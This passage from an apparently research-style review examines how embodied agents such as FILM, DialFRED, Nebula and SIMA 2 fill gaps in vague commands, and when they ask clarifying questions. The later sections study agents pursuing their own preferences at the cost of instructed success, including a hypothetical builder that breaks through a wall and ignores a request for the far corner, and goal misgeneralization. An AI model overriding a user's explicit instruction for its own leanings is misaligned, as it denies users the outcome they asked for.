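Templates can also make a specific command vague. Inoue and Ohashi explain that the plan stores only the names of objects, so any colour or location in the command is lost, and "the red mug on the table" becomes "mug". They write that the agent then takes a random mug, whereas FILM's published procedure takes the closest. Perhaps by "random" they mean only that the choice ignores the description. The difference matters here because an agent that really chose at random would have no default for which mug to take. In ALFRED, which mug the agent takes rarely matters, because most tasks accept any object of the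 right kind.

### Whether agents follow the steps they receive

If a goal line nearly determines the plan, an agent that also gets step-by-step instructions may not need to follow them closely. In *Are you doing what I say?*, Chiang, Yeh and colleagues (2021) measured how well two trained networks tracked the current step in their instructions. For each action, they found the word with the highest attention weight, which sets how much the network draws on each word, and checked whether that word belonged to the step the demonstration had reached. The *boundary adherence score* is the share of actions for which it did.

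ALFRED's original network scored 0.59 in familiar rooms and 0.35 in new ones for tracking its place in the instructions. Spreading attention evenly would have scored 0.29 and 0.33, so the network was barely better than that in new rooms. A later network, MOCA, scored 0.45 and 0.44. Despite its lower tracking score in familiar rooms, MOCA completed 19.2% of the tasks there, compared with 3.7% for the original network.

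Chiang and colleagues also gave MOCA a counter for the current step and trained it to count correctly. Success rose only from 19.2% to 19.5% in familiar rooms and from 3.8% to 3.9% in new ones, which is evidence against their expectation that keeping track of the steps would be the key to success.

Their score is limited evidence about defaults, because it measures which words a network uses, not whether its actions match them. An agent could attend to the wrong sentence and still rinse the mug, since rinsing usually comes next.

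### Shorter instructions, and questions

In *DialFRED*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) regard ALFRED's regularity as a flaw. They observe that models could do very well by classifying the task type from the goal line, without the step-by-step instructions. To make the wording matter more, they split and merged ALFRED's eight kinds of sub-goal into 25, and wrote some instructions that mention only the main action. An agent told to "open the microwave" may have to walk across the kitchen first, or may already be standing there.

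Gao and colleagues added these instructions to make the language ambiguous, but many of them leave only the steps unspecified. The agent can tell that the microwave should end up open, for example. But if there are two knives on the table, "Pick up the knife" also leaves the goal unclear, because the agent can't tell which one the speaker wants just by looking.

DialFRED agents can ask where an object is, what it looks like, or which way to turn, and a program with full access to the simulator answers. To teach agents what to ask, Gao and colleagues collected 53,000 questions and answers from paid workers. When two people each chose a question for the same sub-goal, their agreement was only 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people disagree this much about what an instruction is missing, there may be no single right question for an agent to learn.

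One network, the questioner, first learned to imitate the workers' questions. Reinforcement learning then gave it 1 point for a completed task and subtracted 0.05 for each question and 0.01 for each step, so asking a question raised the score only if the answer helped enough to outweigh the penalty. A second network carried out the task.

In new rooms, an agent that couldn't ask questions succeeded 18.3% of the time. An agent trained to ask questions succeeded 33.6% of the time, with an average of 0.71 questions per task. Random questions gave 27.9%, so most of the improvement came from having any answers, and a smaller part from asking the right question. About two thirds of the trained agent's questions were about where something was, and the answer is useful even when there is only one knife in the room. The gain of 15.3 percentage points therefore includes a good deal of help with finding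 things, as well as clarification of what the speaker meant.

### Household tests in 2025 and 2026

ALFRED is still difficult for agents that have to work from images. In new test rooms, the language-model planner in *AtomTree* (2026) completed 41.20% of tasks, about the same as Prompter's 41.53% from the goal line in 2022. But it used limited supervision, and the best earlier planner without task-specific training had reached only 13.47%. In familiar test rooms, *RePlan-Bot* (2026) reports 49.23%, compared with Prompter's 47.95% from the goal line and 51.17% with the step-by-step instructions.

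Agents do much better when they can read a description of the room and write their actions as text. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 97% across 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text version of ALFRED's tasks, though these belong to only six types. *RoboAgent* (2026) describes ALFWorld and one other test as built on ALFRED, with different actions and styles of instruction. High scores on such tests are evidence that language models know the usual ways of heating and cleaning things, but not strong evidence of what the models do when there is no usual way to carry out a command.

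The change of planner matters more for defaults than the scores do. A language model can write its own steps, drawing on its training text and prompt instead of a template. Some newer planners, including AtomTree's, can also revise the plan partway through, which FILM and Prompter can't do. The source of a default is therefore harder to trace, because researchers no longer have a list of steps to look up.

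Two recent tests make a silent default costly by giving the speaker a particular object in mind. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen commands that differ in one detail. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", in a kitchen that also has a glass one. AmbiK is entirely in text, and it groups the vague commands by what a good agent should do:

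- In 42% of the pairs the answer depends on the speaker's preferences, as with the mug, and the agent should ask.
- In 42.5% it is common sense, such as using a toaster for toast, and the agent should simply get on with it.
- The other 15.5% concern safety, such as choosing a plate that can go in the microwave. Here too the agent should usually work out the answer itself, but an unnecessary question does less harm.

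Ivanova and colleagues tested several methods for deciding when to ask. Three of them use *conformal prediction*, which keeps a set of possible next actions large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if only one action remains in the set and asks if there are more. The agents nearly always asked or nearly never did, whether or not the command was ambiguous. Most of them rarely asked, probably because the models gave their first choice a much higher score than the alternatives.

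A language model can be very confident about which mug to use even when nothing in the command supports its choice. A method that relies on this confidence will treat a strong default as a clear instruction. Ivanova and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small Llama models, which are now old, so current models may do better. AmbiK measures whether the agent asks and whether its options include the right one. Counting which mug each model chose when it didn't ask would be more useful for studying defaults, and AmbiK's pairs would suit that well.

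*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests a simulated robot that sees through a camera. In its task, Ask-to-Act, the robot gets an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups, only one of which the user wants. The robot can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, size or location, but should ask as few as possible.

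The researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning. A language model with access to the simulator's information identified useful steps and questions, and the robot earned reward for them. The trained model outperformed every alternative tested, including GPT-4o, by 40.3% in new scenes and by 19.1% on new tasks that required more questions. When the reward covered only progress on the task and not good questions, performance was close to random. At least in this set-up, the ability to clarify a vague command by asking questions depended heavily on what the training rewarded.

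### What a template default can show about preferences

FILM heats food in a microwave whatever the food, the room or the wording. This consistency meets part of the working definition of a preference, and someone who could only watch FILM might conclude that it likes microwaves. But FILM doesn't try different ways to heat food. If the microwave were broken, it would repeat the same step until it ran out of time or reached the limit of ten failed actions. It wouldn't try the stove, because its plan has no step for that.

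The rule of taking the closest mug is harder to dismiss as a preference. FILM finds a way around obstacles, and if it fails to pick up the mug, it backs away and tries again. If the speaker asks for the red mug and a blue one is closer, FILM takes the blue one, in every room and by whatever route is open, and so fails the task. Read literally, the working definition implies that FILM has a preference for nearby mugs.

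We know that FILM has no such preference because we can read its program. This makes template agents a useful check on any test for preferences, since a test that finds one in FILM is too easy to pass. FILM's failure here shouldn't count as a sacrifice, because an agent can give up success only if it could have succeeded. To check that, an experimenter should first put the two mugs at the same distance and see whether the agent reliably picks the red one. FILM would pick it only by chance, because the word "red" never reaches the part of the program that chooses the mug.

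## The view that defaults are guesses about what the speaker wants

FILM drops the word "red" before it chooses a mug. A helpful person would use that word and also infer what the speaker left unsaid. Someone who asks for "a mug" in a kitchen with one clean mug and one dirty mug almost certainly wants the clean one, and didn't say so because the listener could work it out. On this view, a default is an estimate of what this speaker would have added if they had kept talking.

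The view's main strength is that it explains why commands have gaps. Describing everything takes time, so speakers leave out whatever they expect a cooperative listener to supply. The philosopher Paul Grice based his account of conversation on similar expectations, such as that speakers normally give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. If he was right, a gap rarely means that any choice will do. For example, an architect who has just had towers built in three corners and asks for another "in a corner" means the fourth. A builder that goes to the nearest corner out of habit may pick one that already has a tower.

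### When a question is worth asking

Sometimes the listener can't work out what the speaker wants and has to choose between guessing and asking. Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, W the cost to the speaker of a wrong guess, and Q the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the listener should ask when

(1 − p) W > Q

The left side is the expected number of extra moves from guessing. Suppose an architect wants a five-block tower in a particular corner, and the builder's best guess, the nearest corner, is right with probability p = 0.4. Fixing a tower in the wrong corner takes ten block moves, five to take it down and five to rebuild it. Guessing therefore adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 moves on average, so if a question takes as long as three moves, the builder should ask. With a single block, a wrong guess adds only two moves, and guessing adds 1.2 on average, so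 the builder should place the block and see whether the architect objects.

Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a question. If the architect would be happy with any corner, W is zero and the builder should build without asking, however uncertain it is. If the mistake is permanent, like slicing the only apple in the room, W may be so high that the agent should ask even when it is 95% sure. The kitchen robots in AmbiK that asked whenever more than one action remained plausible ignored W.

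### What an omission tells the listener

The rule needs a value for p, and the speaker's choice of words can help to supply one. The *rational speech acts* model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, describes how. It has three steps:

L₀(g | u) ∝ m(u, g) P(g)

S₁(u | g) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(g | u) − k(u)])

L₁(g | u) ∝ S₁(u | g) P(g)

Here g is what the speaker wants, u is what they say, and P(g) is how likely each wish was before they spoke. L₀ is a listener who takes words literally, with m(u, g) equal to 1 if the words fit the wish and 0 if they don't. S₁ is a speaker who prefers wording that would lead L₀ to the right wish with little effort, where k(u) is the effort and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the better wording. L₁ is the listener we are interested in, who infers the wish from the words by assuming the speaker is like S₁.

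In the tower example, P(g) is 0.4 for the nearest corner and 0.2 for each of the others. The architect can either say "a corner", which has an effort of 0, or name the corner they want, which has an effort of 0.69. With α set to 1, that effort halves the weight of naming the corner. For an architect who wants the nearest corner, "a corner" has a weight of 0.4 and the name has a weight of 0.5, so they say "a corner" with probability 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. For any other corner, the weights are 0.2 and 0.5, and the probability is 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29.

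| Corner the architect wants | Before they speak | Chance they say only "a corner" | After they say "a corner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The short phrase makes the nearest corner more likely, because an architect who wanted another corner would more often have named it. Even so, guessing would waste an average of 4.9 moves, so the builder should still ask. If the architect chooses words more carefully (α = 4), the probability of the nearest corner rises to 0.89 and the average waste falls to 1.1 moves, so the builder can build without asking.

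The last step has the same form as the formula for a cloned policy, p(g | o, c) ∝ p(c | o, g) p(g | o), which is why the two views are hard to separate. Cloning learns p(c | o, g) from recordings of what people said, while the speech-act model derives it from what else this speaker could have said and how much effort that would have taken. If the architect can't see where the builder is standing, the architect has little idea which corner is nearest, and a builder that reasons about the speaker should stop favouring that corner. A builder with a copied habit would keep going there unless its recordings included architects who couldn't see the builder either.

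The model also needs a source for P(g). If all four corners start out equally likely, hearing "a corner" leaves them equally likely, because a speaker would use the phrase equally often for each. Reasoning about the speaker can strengthen an existing leaning toward one corner, but it can't create one in this case, so a speaker-inferring agent still relies on something like the training prior. The agent would have to treat that prior as evidence about what people want and set it aside when this speaker is different.

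None of the builders discussed below calculates these formulas. They can only be judged on whether they behave roughly as the formulas recommend.

### The two questions in the IGLU competitions

Human builders do ask clarifying questions. In *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) counted 126 of them among the 871 messages in the 47 complete games that the IGLU organisers collected for their first competition, or about one in seven. They thought a builder agent that could ask its own questions was too difficult for that year's entrants, so they left it for later.

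For the 2022 competition, Kiseleva and colleagues split the problem into deciding whether an instruction needs clarification and, if it does, deciding what to ask. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes the data and reports how the entrants did.

One paid worker built something and wrote an instruction for it. A second worker then either carried out the instruction or marked it as unclear and wrote a question. Workers marked 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions (13%) as unclear. Most of their questions were about colour, direction, the number of blocks, or which existing blocks to change.

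The other 87% of instructions may also have left details open. If an instruction named no colour and a worker simply used blue blocks, the instruction counted as clear. The 13% includes only instructions that a worker thought were worth asking about, and the set-up discouraged questions. Workers who marked an instruction as unclear also had to write a question, or the organisers discarded the submission with a warning, while a wrong guess probably had little consequence for them. The organisers also removed instructions of fewer than five words, such as "build a tower", which are often the most open.

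Mohanty and colleagues then had three annotators reassess 100 of the instructions, and their agreement was only "fair" on a standard scale. The researchers take this as a sign that ambiguity is subjective. The ask-or-act rule suggests that annotators could also disagree because one minds being wrong more than another, even if they see the same gap and make the same guess about it.

The three best teams averaged an F1 score of 0.76 for deciding when to ask. F1 combines the share of a system's detections that are right with the share of true cases it detects, and the organisers averaged it over clear and unclear instructions. On the published test data, a system that called every instruction clear would score about 0.47, so the entrants had learned a lot about when people ask.

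The second question was harder to score. The organisers had planned to have systems write their own questions and to compare the wording with human questions. They instead gave the systems a pool of human questions to rank, partly because several different questions can be right for the same instruction. The three best teams averaged a *mean reciprocal rank* of 0.58. A system would score 1 if it always ranked the worker's actual question first, and 0.5 if it always ranked it second.

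None of these systems had to weigh asking a question against guessing. They earned credit for agreeing with the workers, and the score did not account for the harm from a mistake or the burden of asking a question. The agents that placed blocks competed separately and could not ask questions. The best of them reached an F1 of 0.254 against the target structures.

Mohanty and colleagues also had people play with three of these building agents, two at a time, and pick the better one. No agent finished its task, and the players complained that the agents responded poorly and didn't do what they were told. The organisers report some agreement between the players' preferences and the F1 scores. But their own baseline agent, which had the lowest F1 score of the three, beat the second-best agent in nine of fifteen games. Fifteen games are too few to prove much, but the result gives little reason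 to think that a small difference in F1 reflects a difference in how well an agent guesses what people want.

### Builders that can build or ask

Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022), in *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, built a single network that could either act or ask for clarification. They first sorted all 4,904 of the builders' messages in the 509 human conversations into eight types. Two types count as requests for clarification. Questions about an instruction, such as "What color?", made up 19% of the messages, and questions about the task as a whole, such as "What's next?", made up another 5%.

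A further 21% were *verification questions*, such as "Is this the cross you wanted?", which builders asked about blocks they had already placed. Human builders checked their work slightly more often than they asked about an instruction. This fits the ask-or-act rule, since a wrong block is easy to remove. Counting only the questions asked before building therefore understates how much people rely on their architect to settle details.

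The network reads the conversation and a grid showing the blocks, then predicts whether the human builder went on to build, asked for clarification, or said something else.

| What the human builder did | Network chose to build | Network chose to ask | Network chose something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 93.8% | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Asked for clarification | 22.1% | 63.8% | 14.1% |
| Said something else | 35.8% | 36.9% | 27.3% |

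The 22.1% are the cases that matter most for defaults. A person wanted more information, and the network would have gone ahead without it.

Overall the network was right 80% of the time. This is a modest improvement over always building, which would be right 75% of the time because building accounts for 1,616 of the 2,145 test cases. The network also asked questions more often than the human builders did. Judging from the percentages, it chose to ask in roughly 310 cases, and a person had asked in only about a third of them. In most of the other cases, the human builder had said something else, such as a greeting.

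When Shi and colleagues trained the network to place blocks as well as choose between building, asking and talking, its accuracy at choosing fell to 72%, below what it would have scored by always building. Its F1 score for placing blocks fell from 35.0% to 28.4%. The network had to decide when to ask a question but never had to write one.

How readily the builder asked for clarification also depended on how the researchers sampled its training cases. People asked for clarification in about 9% of the cases, but Shi and colleagues sampled them so that building, asking and everything else came up equally often, a common remedy when one category is rare. If trained on the original mixture, the builder would probably have asked less, even though the architects and the consequences of a mistake would have been the same.

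Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents*, designed a builder that comes closer to the reasoning behind the rule. It works as follows:

1. The builder reads the instruction and predicts which blocks to place.
2. A second model guesses one detail, such as the number of blocks or the part of the grid they belong in.
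3. The builder receives this guess as an extra sentence, for example "Place the block in the top left", and predicts again.
4. If the number of blocks it places changes by more than a set threshold, the builder asks about that detail.

A question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the builder does. This procedure checks for that directly, without needing anyone to label instructions as unclear first. But it would miss some of the gaps that produce defaults. A tower has the same number of blocks whichever corner it's in, so a hint that moved it to another corner wouldn't prompt a question. The two models also learned from the same kind of data. If both tend to choose the same corner, the second model's hint will agree with the builder's first choice, and the builder will treat its default as confirmed.

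### What Nebula learned from human builders

Nebula, the fine-tuned language model from the tower example, predicts only where to place and remove blocks, so it has to guess every detail the instruction leaves open. Its mistakes give some idea of what those guesses are based on.

Chaturvedi and colleagues compared it with Neural Builder, an earlier network trained on the same conversations. Neural Builder saw the latest instruction, the one before it, the moves in between and the current blocks. Nebula received the entire conversation and every move up to that point. Its exact-match F1 on the test conversations was 0.39, against 0.20 for the earlier network. (The builder by Shi and colleagues had reached 39.4%, but it received the human's actual moves before each prediction, which makes the task easier.)

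Nebula started from Llama-3-8B, a much more capable model than anything in Neural Builder, so the extra context can't explain all of its improvement. Chaturvedi and colleagues measured the effect of context separately in 254 test cases where the relevant discussion was longer than Neural Builder's short window. A version of Nebula trained on whole discussions scored 0.35 with the whole discussion and 0.31 with the short window. Its training gave it an advantage with whole discussions, but the result still fits the speaker view, because earlier remarks and corrections help to show what the architect wants and Nebula made some use of them.

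The exact-match measure compares each block with the human builder's, so it rewards predicting what the builder did, whether or not the architect cared. It can't show how much of an agent's default is a guess about what the architect wants. If an architect would accept any corner and human builders used all four equally often, even a perfect agent would match the recording only one time in four. If human builders instead went to the nearest corner seven times in ten, an agent would score best by always going there.

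The recordings can also cut a guess off partway. In one, the architect wants a yellow block on the side of a column. The builder places one near the bottom, removes it, places one three levels higher and types "there?". The measure counts these three moves as the complete correct answer, even though the builder was still finding out what the architect meant.

Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore wrote 1,368 simple instructions and checked the results with short programs that accept any correct outcome, including a tower in any of the four corners. Nebula always used the right colour and built every tower correctly, but when the instruction gave a location, it put only 56% of the towers in a suitable place, and only 38% of all the shapes it built correctly. The strict measure is therefore not the only reason for Nebula's low F1, because Nebula often missed the location even when several would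 have been accepted.

In a second set of instructions, Nebula had to add a block to a structure or remove one. Chaturvedi and colleagues then trained it further on part of this set and tested it on the rest.

| Where to place the block | Correct before extra training | Correct after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Touching the structure | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| Not touching the structure | 7.5% | 97.8% |
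| To the side of it | 98.1% | 87.7% |
| On top of it | 74.2% | 79.7% |

Most of the board satisfies "not touching", yet Nebula usually put the block against the structure. Neural Builder did the same, getting 98.3% correct for "touching" and 0.5% for "not touching". The two networks are very different, but they learned from the same human conversations, in which a new block presumably almost always went next to an old one. That makes habit the better explanation here. A builder trying to work out what the architect wanted shouldn't have needed to guess, because the instruction explicitly ruled out touching.

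The extra training included 109 examples of "touching" and "not touching", all with squares or rectangles, and the test used other shapes. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that Nebula had learned the concept of contact, at least for their artificial instructions. Its score on the human conversations stayed at 0.39. A small amount of data that directly contradicts a strong habit can thus override it. "Not touching" is still underspecified, and it would be interesting to know which permitted cells the retrained builder preferred.

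The errors with "on top of" have a different cause. Nebula usually chose the right place but put down several blocks when the instruction asked for "a block". If any number of blocks counts as correct, its success rate rises from 74.2% to 97.2%.

A builder who places two blocks has still literally followed the instruction "place a blue block on top of that". But an architect who wanted two would probably have said "two", so on the speech-act model a cooperative listener places one. People make this inference almost without noticing. Nebula had modest skill at following ordinary building conversations, yet it often failed to act on this inference. Chaturvedi and colleagues suspect that it has a limited grasp of how phrases like "a block" work. Nebula is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may well not have this problem.

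### SIMA 2 and its reasons

SIMA 2 is more likely to be guessing what the speaker wants, because its language model learned from large amounts of human writing before any game training. That game training had several parts, which the paper *SIMA 2* describes.

The SIMA Team mixed human play with Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model could still reason and hold a conversation. But recordings of people playing don't include the players' thoughts, so the team picked a relatively small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, write reasoning and dialogue to go with them. The text had to fit what the player could see and then did. The team calls this *bridge data* because it connects the language to the actions.

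In the reinforcement learning that followed, people entered games at random points, looked around and suggested tasks to do from there. Programs checked whether SIMA 2 had completed these tasks, and the agent could also earn reward for correctly answering a question about the scene.

With this training, SIMA 2 could follow the command "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." It first reasoned in text that the description meant the red house down the street, then told the user so and went there. SIMA 1 had learned only the words in its game recordings, so it is very unlikely to have managed this. Working out what a speaker means from an unusual description is part of what the speaker view requires.

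It is a weak example of a default, though, because the command leaves no choice of house if only one is red. A street with two red houses would be more informative, particularly if the speaker had just been talking about one of them.

SIMA 2's written reasoning may not show how it chooses, because in the bridge data a person acted first and Gemini Pro supplied a suitable reason afterwards. SIMA 2 may therefore have learned to write the kind of reason that usually accompanies an action. If it wrote "the user probably wants the nearest one" before walking to the nearest house, that could be a plausible description of a habit, or it could be the real cause, since at run time SIMA 2 writes its reasoning before it acts and takes it into account. An experimenter could test this by changing the written reason and seeing whether SIMA 2 walks somewhere else.

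A better example of adapting to a speaker comes from a version in which Gemini Pro gives SIMA 2 its instructions. The user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", and the combined agent then went left when told to go right. "Go right" means "go left" only for this speaker in this conversation. When the user finished with "Was nice to play!", the agent replied that it had not enjoyed playing. Perhaps that was the right response to a joke, but most people would assume the rule didn't apply to goodbyes. The SIMA Team adds that SIMA 2 on its own tends to respond to the immediate task rather than to what the user said earlier, which limits how much it can learn about a particular speaker.

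The evidence for SIMA 2's ability to ask clarifying questions is thin. *SIMA 2* mentions it in a single sentence and gives no figures for how often the agent asks or whether its questions help. In all the measured tasks, the agent receives a text instruction and responds with key presses and mouse movements. Some time limits are as short as three seconds, too short for a conversation. The appendices don't measure clarification either.

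In one of those demonstrations, the user thinks of an object in the game world, and the combined agent has to identify it by exploring and asking questions, as in the party game. The agent asks sensible questions and uses the answers to decide where to look. Both are useful for clarifying a command, but the game requires the agent to ask, so the demonstration doesn't show whether it would notice an ambiguous command by itself.

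SIMA 2's rewards give no particular reason to expect it to ask questions. The SIMA Team mentions no rewards for asking, and without such rewards the Ask-to-Act household robot did little better than chance. SIMA 2 started with more knowledge of conversation and might do better, but nobody has published a test.

SIMA 2's later practice in the survival game ASKA shows another way for people's wishes to influence a default. A Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with lower scores for unnecessary actions. The SIMA Team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of attempts. SIMA 2 could learn from these scores to avoid pointless detours that most people would dislike. An estimate of what people want would then have shaped the agent's behavior during training, and the agent would behave considerately without estimating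 anything about the person it was playing with.

### Can asking be a habit too?

An agent that asks a question may have noticed a gap in the command, or it may only have learned that a question belongs at that point in the conversation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the latter from Gopher, a language model built by DeepMind.

Gopher was given ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each contained two unknown numbers, and the solver asked the user for both before giving the answer. When Gopher was then given new expressions with one or three unknowns, it asked for the values it needed. When an expression contained only ordinary numbers, it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

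Under the ask-or-act rule, this question has a drawback and no benefit. But the ten examples fitted two rules equally well, one of asking for any missing values before answering and one of always asking at least one question before answering. Only an expression with nothing missing could distinguish them, and there Gopher followed the second rule. Gopher is now several generations old, and a current model would be unlikely to ask what 6 is. But the problem remains for any agent that learned to ask from examples in which a question was always appropriate.

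The same suspicion applies to the builders and household agents. Shi and colleagues' network learned from data with an artificially high proportion of questions, and the DialFRED questioner learned under a fixed penalty per question. If their developers had chosen other proportions or penalties, the agents would probably have asked more or less often in the same situations.

A defender of the speaker view can accept all this. People also learn when to ask, partly by copying others and partly from being told off for a bad guess, and we don't conclude that their questions are meaningless. Even Gopher was sensitive to what was missing when at least one value was unknown. The speaker view needs an agent's questions to respond to the things that make asking worthwhile. For example, the builder should stop asking about colour once the architect names one, ask more when a mistake is hard to undo,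 and ask less when the architect is slow to reply. An agent that did all this in situations its training didn't cover would be doing what the speaker view claims, even if it had learned the skill from examples.

The builders have met only the easiest part of that standard. Shi and colleagues' network asked in 64% of the cases where a person had asked and in 4% of those where a person had built, so its questions were more selective than Gopher's. It may have been responding to real gaps in the instructions, or to simpler cues such as the start of a conversation, when people tend to ask what they are going to build. Neither Shi and colleagues nor the IGLU organisers tested whether changing the penalty for a mistake or for a question changed how often the agents asked.

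## The view that some defaults are the agent's own preferences

The builder might head for the nearest corner because its policy works towards a goal of its own, such as a short walk, and an open command leaves it free to pursue that goal. A builder that only copies its recordings, or only tries to give its architect what they want, has no preference of its own about where the tower goes. The preference explanation has the least direct evidence from game agents. Most of the measurements come from chat models, which answer in text and don't control a character.

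### What it takes to have a preference

Each of the three conditions in the working definition rules out a simpler explanation. The tendency must hold across commands and settings, because a builder that favours the near corner after "in a corner" but not after "in one of the corners" is responding to a phrase. The agent must act on it by varied means, because FILM, the household agent with handwritten templates, is running a routine when it heats food. The agent must also give up some instructed success for it, because a builder that takes the near corner only when any corner would do may just be breaking a tie.

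A little algebra shows why the cost matters. Suppose the builder chooses the corner with the highest value of

V = S + βL

Here S is the probability that the architect accepts the tower, L is 1 for the near corner and 0 for the others, and β is the strength of the builder's leaning. If every corner is equally acceptable, S is the same everywhere, and the near corner wins whenever β is above zero. Builders with β = 0.001 and β = 0.5 would therefore build the same hundred towers. If the architect instead asks for the far corner, so that S is 0.9 there and 0.1 at the near one, the builder disobeys only when β is greater than 0.8. A default alone can therefore show that an agent has a leaning, but not how strong it is.

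This definition will miss an agent whose leaning never reduces its success, just as watching a waiter bring tea to a customer who orders it won't reveal that he loves coffee. We can learn the waiter's taste from what he buys on his day off, but a game agent rarely has time off from its task, so lost success is often the only sign of a preference that an experimenter can observe. Without that sign, the agent would be very hard to distinguish from one with a habit.

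The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a more permissive view, a form of *interpretationism*, on which an agent has a preference if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having one, whatever its insides are like. The easiest way to predict a good chess program is to assume that it wants to win. FILM is a harder case because, although we can predict where it will go by assuming that it wants a nearby mug, someone who has read the program can predict that and also that FILM will ignore the word "red". The working definition keeps Dennett's method and adds conditions under which assuming a preference lets us predict something that a simple rule doesn't, such as what the agent will do when its usual route is closed.

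A stricter view requires the agent to represent its goal internally and to act on that representation. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Researchers can look for such representations with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's internal activity that they fit to predict something. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes predicted which of two tasks the open models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would choose. Probes fitted to the models' usual assistant character also predicted their choices when they played other characters.

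That is evidence that the networks contain information about how attractive a task is to them. But a probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so its success alone doesn't meet the stricter standard. To show that the information drives the choice, a researcher has to alter it and see whether the choice changes. The working definition is easier to apply to game agents, because an experimenter can test it without access to the network's internals.

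### A learned preference can still be the agent's own

A preference can be an agent's own even if it came from training. People acquire preferences too. Someone who grew up eating very spicy food may cross a city to find it, and that preference is theirs even though they learned it from their parents. If coming from training data disqualified a preference, no trained agent could have one, and there would be no point in studying its behavior to find out.

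Whether a default is the agent's own preference depends on how it works now. Suppose two builders learned from the same recordings to build in the nearest corner by default, and an experimenter puts a wall in front of that corner. One builder walks into the wall, then drifts to another corner and builds there. The other goes round the wall, and breaks through it if the way round is closed. It sometimes builds in the near corner even when asked for a tower in the far one. Although the two defaults have the same source, only the second builder treats the near corner as something to pursue.

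The opposite mistake is to call a default the agent's own preference because nobody can find its source. A tendency that comes from the random seed matches no pattern in the training data, but it may be as rigid as FILM's default of using the microwave.

A preference can be an agent's own even if other agents share it, just as two people can both like coffee without one getting the taste from the other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar choices, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason.

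Calling the nearest-corner tower a "habit" or an "accident" mainly describes where the default came from, while calling it a "preference" describes what the default does. A default that matches the training frequencies could therefore still be a preference. However, the habit view also implies that the agent should drop the default when the command is clear, which is a prediction about what the default does.

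STEVE-1, the Minecraft agent, sometimes carried on with its prior behaviour despite a clear command. In doing so it gave up success at the instructed task, which meets one part of the definition. That isn't enough, because wandering around Minecraft isn't obviously the pursuit of anything. To call it pursuit, we would need to see STEVE-1 get round obstacles in order to keep wandering.

### What reward can add

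Reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect more than copied habits. In its simplest form, after each attempt it changes the network's weights, θ, in proportion to

R Σ_t ∇_θ log π(a_t | o_t, c)

where R is the reward for the attempt and a_t is the agent's action at step t. The gradient, ∇_θ, is the direction that makes the action more likely. If we fix R at 1 and replace the agent's actions with a person's, we get behavioural cloning. The difference is that R depends on how the attempt turned out. A successful attempt makes everything the agent did in it more likely, including things that didn't help. Over many attempts the accidental actions average out, but anything that regularly goes with reward gets stronger.

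This can produce a default that no player had. Many reinforcement-learning methods *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a tower that takes 20 steps in the near corner is worth 0.99^20 = 0.82, and the same tower after 60 steps in the far corner is worth 0.55. The architect might accept either, but training pushes the builder towards the near one. Penalties for each step, such as the one DialFRED used for its questioner, also favour short attempts.

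Training with reward also gives some reason to expect the agent to vary its means. If the builder starts each attempt in a different place, a fixed series of moves will usually fail, so training favours a policy that responds to where the corner is. A clone can also learn to vary its means without reinforcement learning, because people in the recordings it copies steer around obstacles.

However, the formula doesn't require the network to represent the reward or the outcome. Reward selects for behaviour that works in training, and many internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A builder that has learned to turn towards the nearest edge, follow it and stop where it ends may receive as much reward as one that represents the corner and plans a route to it.

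It also gives the agent little reason to sacrifice reward for its own preference in familiar situations. If the architect names the far corner, building in the near one earns nothing and building in the far one still earns 0.55, so a well-trained builder should obey. A conflict between the instruction and the agent's preference is more likely in a new setting, through goal misgeneralization.

Training with rewards could explain some defaults of SIMA 2 and of the IGLU organisers' own builders, but not those of SIMA 1, which learned only by behavioural cloning. Neither SIMA 2's developers nor the IGLU organisers tested whether their agents had come to pursue anything they would give up task success for.

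### Do language models choose consistently?

SIMA 2 and Nebula also began as language models, and may have kept leanings from before they entered a game. To measure such leanings, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which "state of the world" the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

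Next, they tested whether a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, could account for the choices. Models don't always give the same answer, so they treated the utility of each outcome o as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

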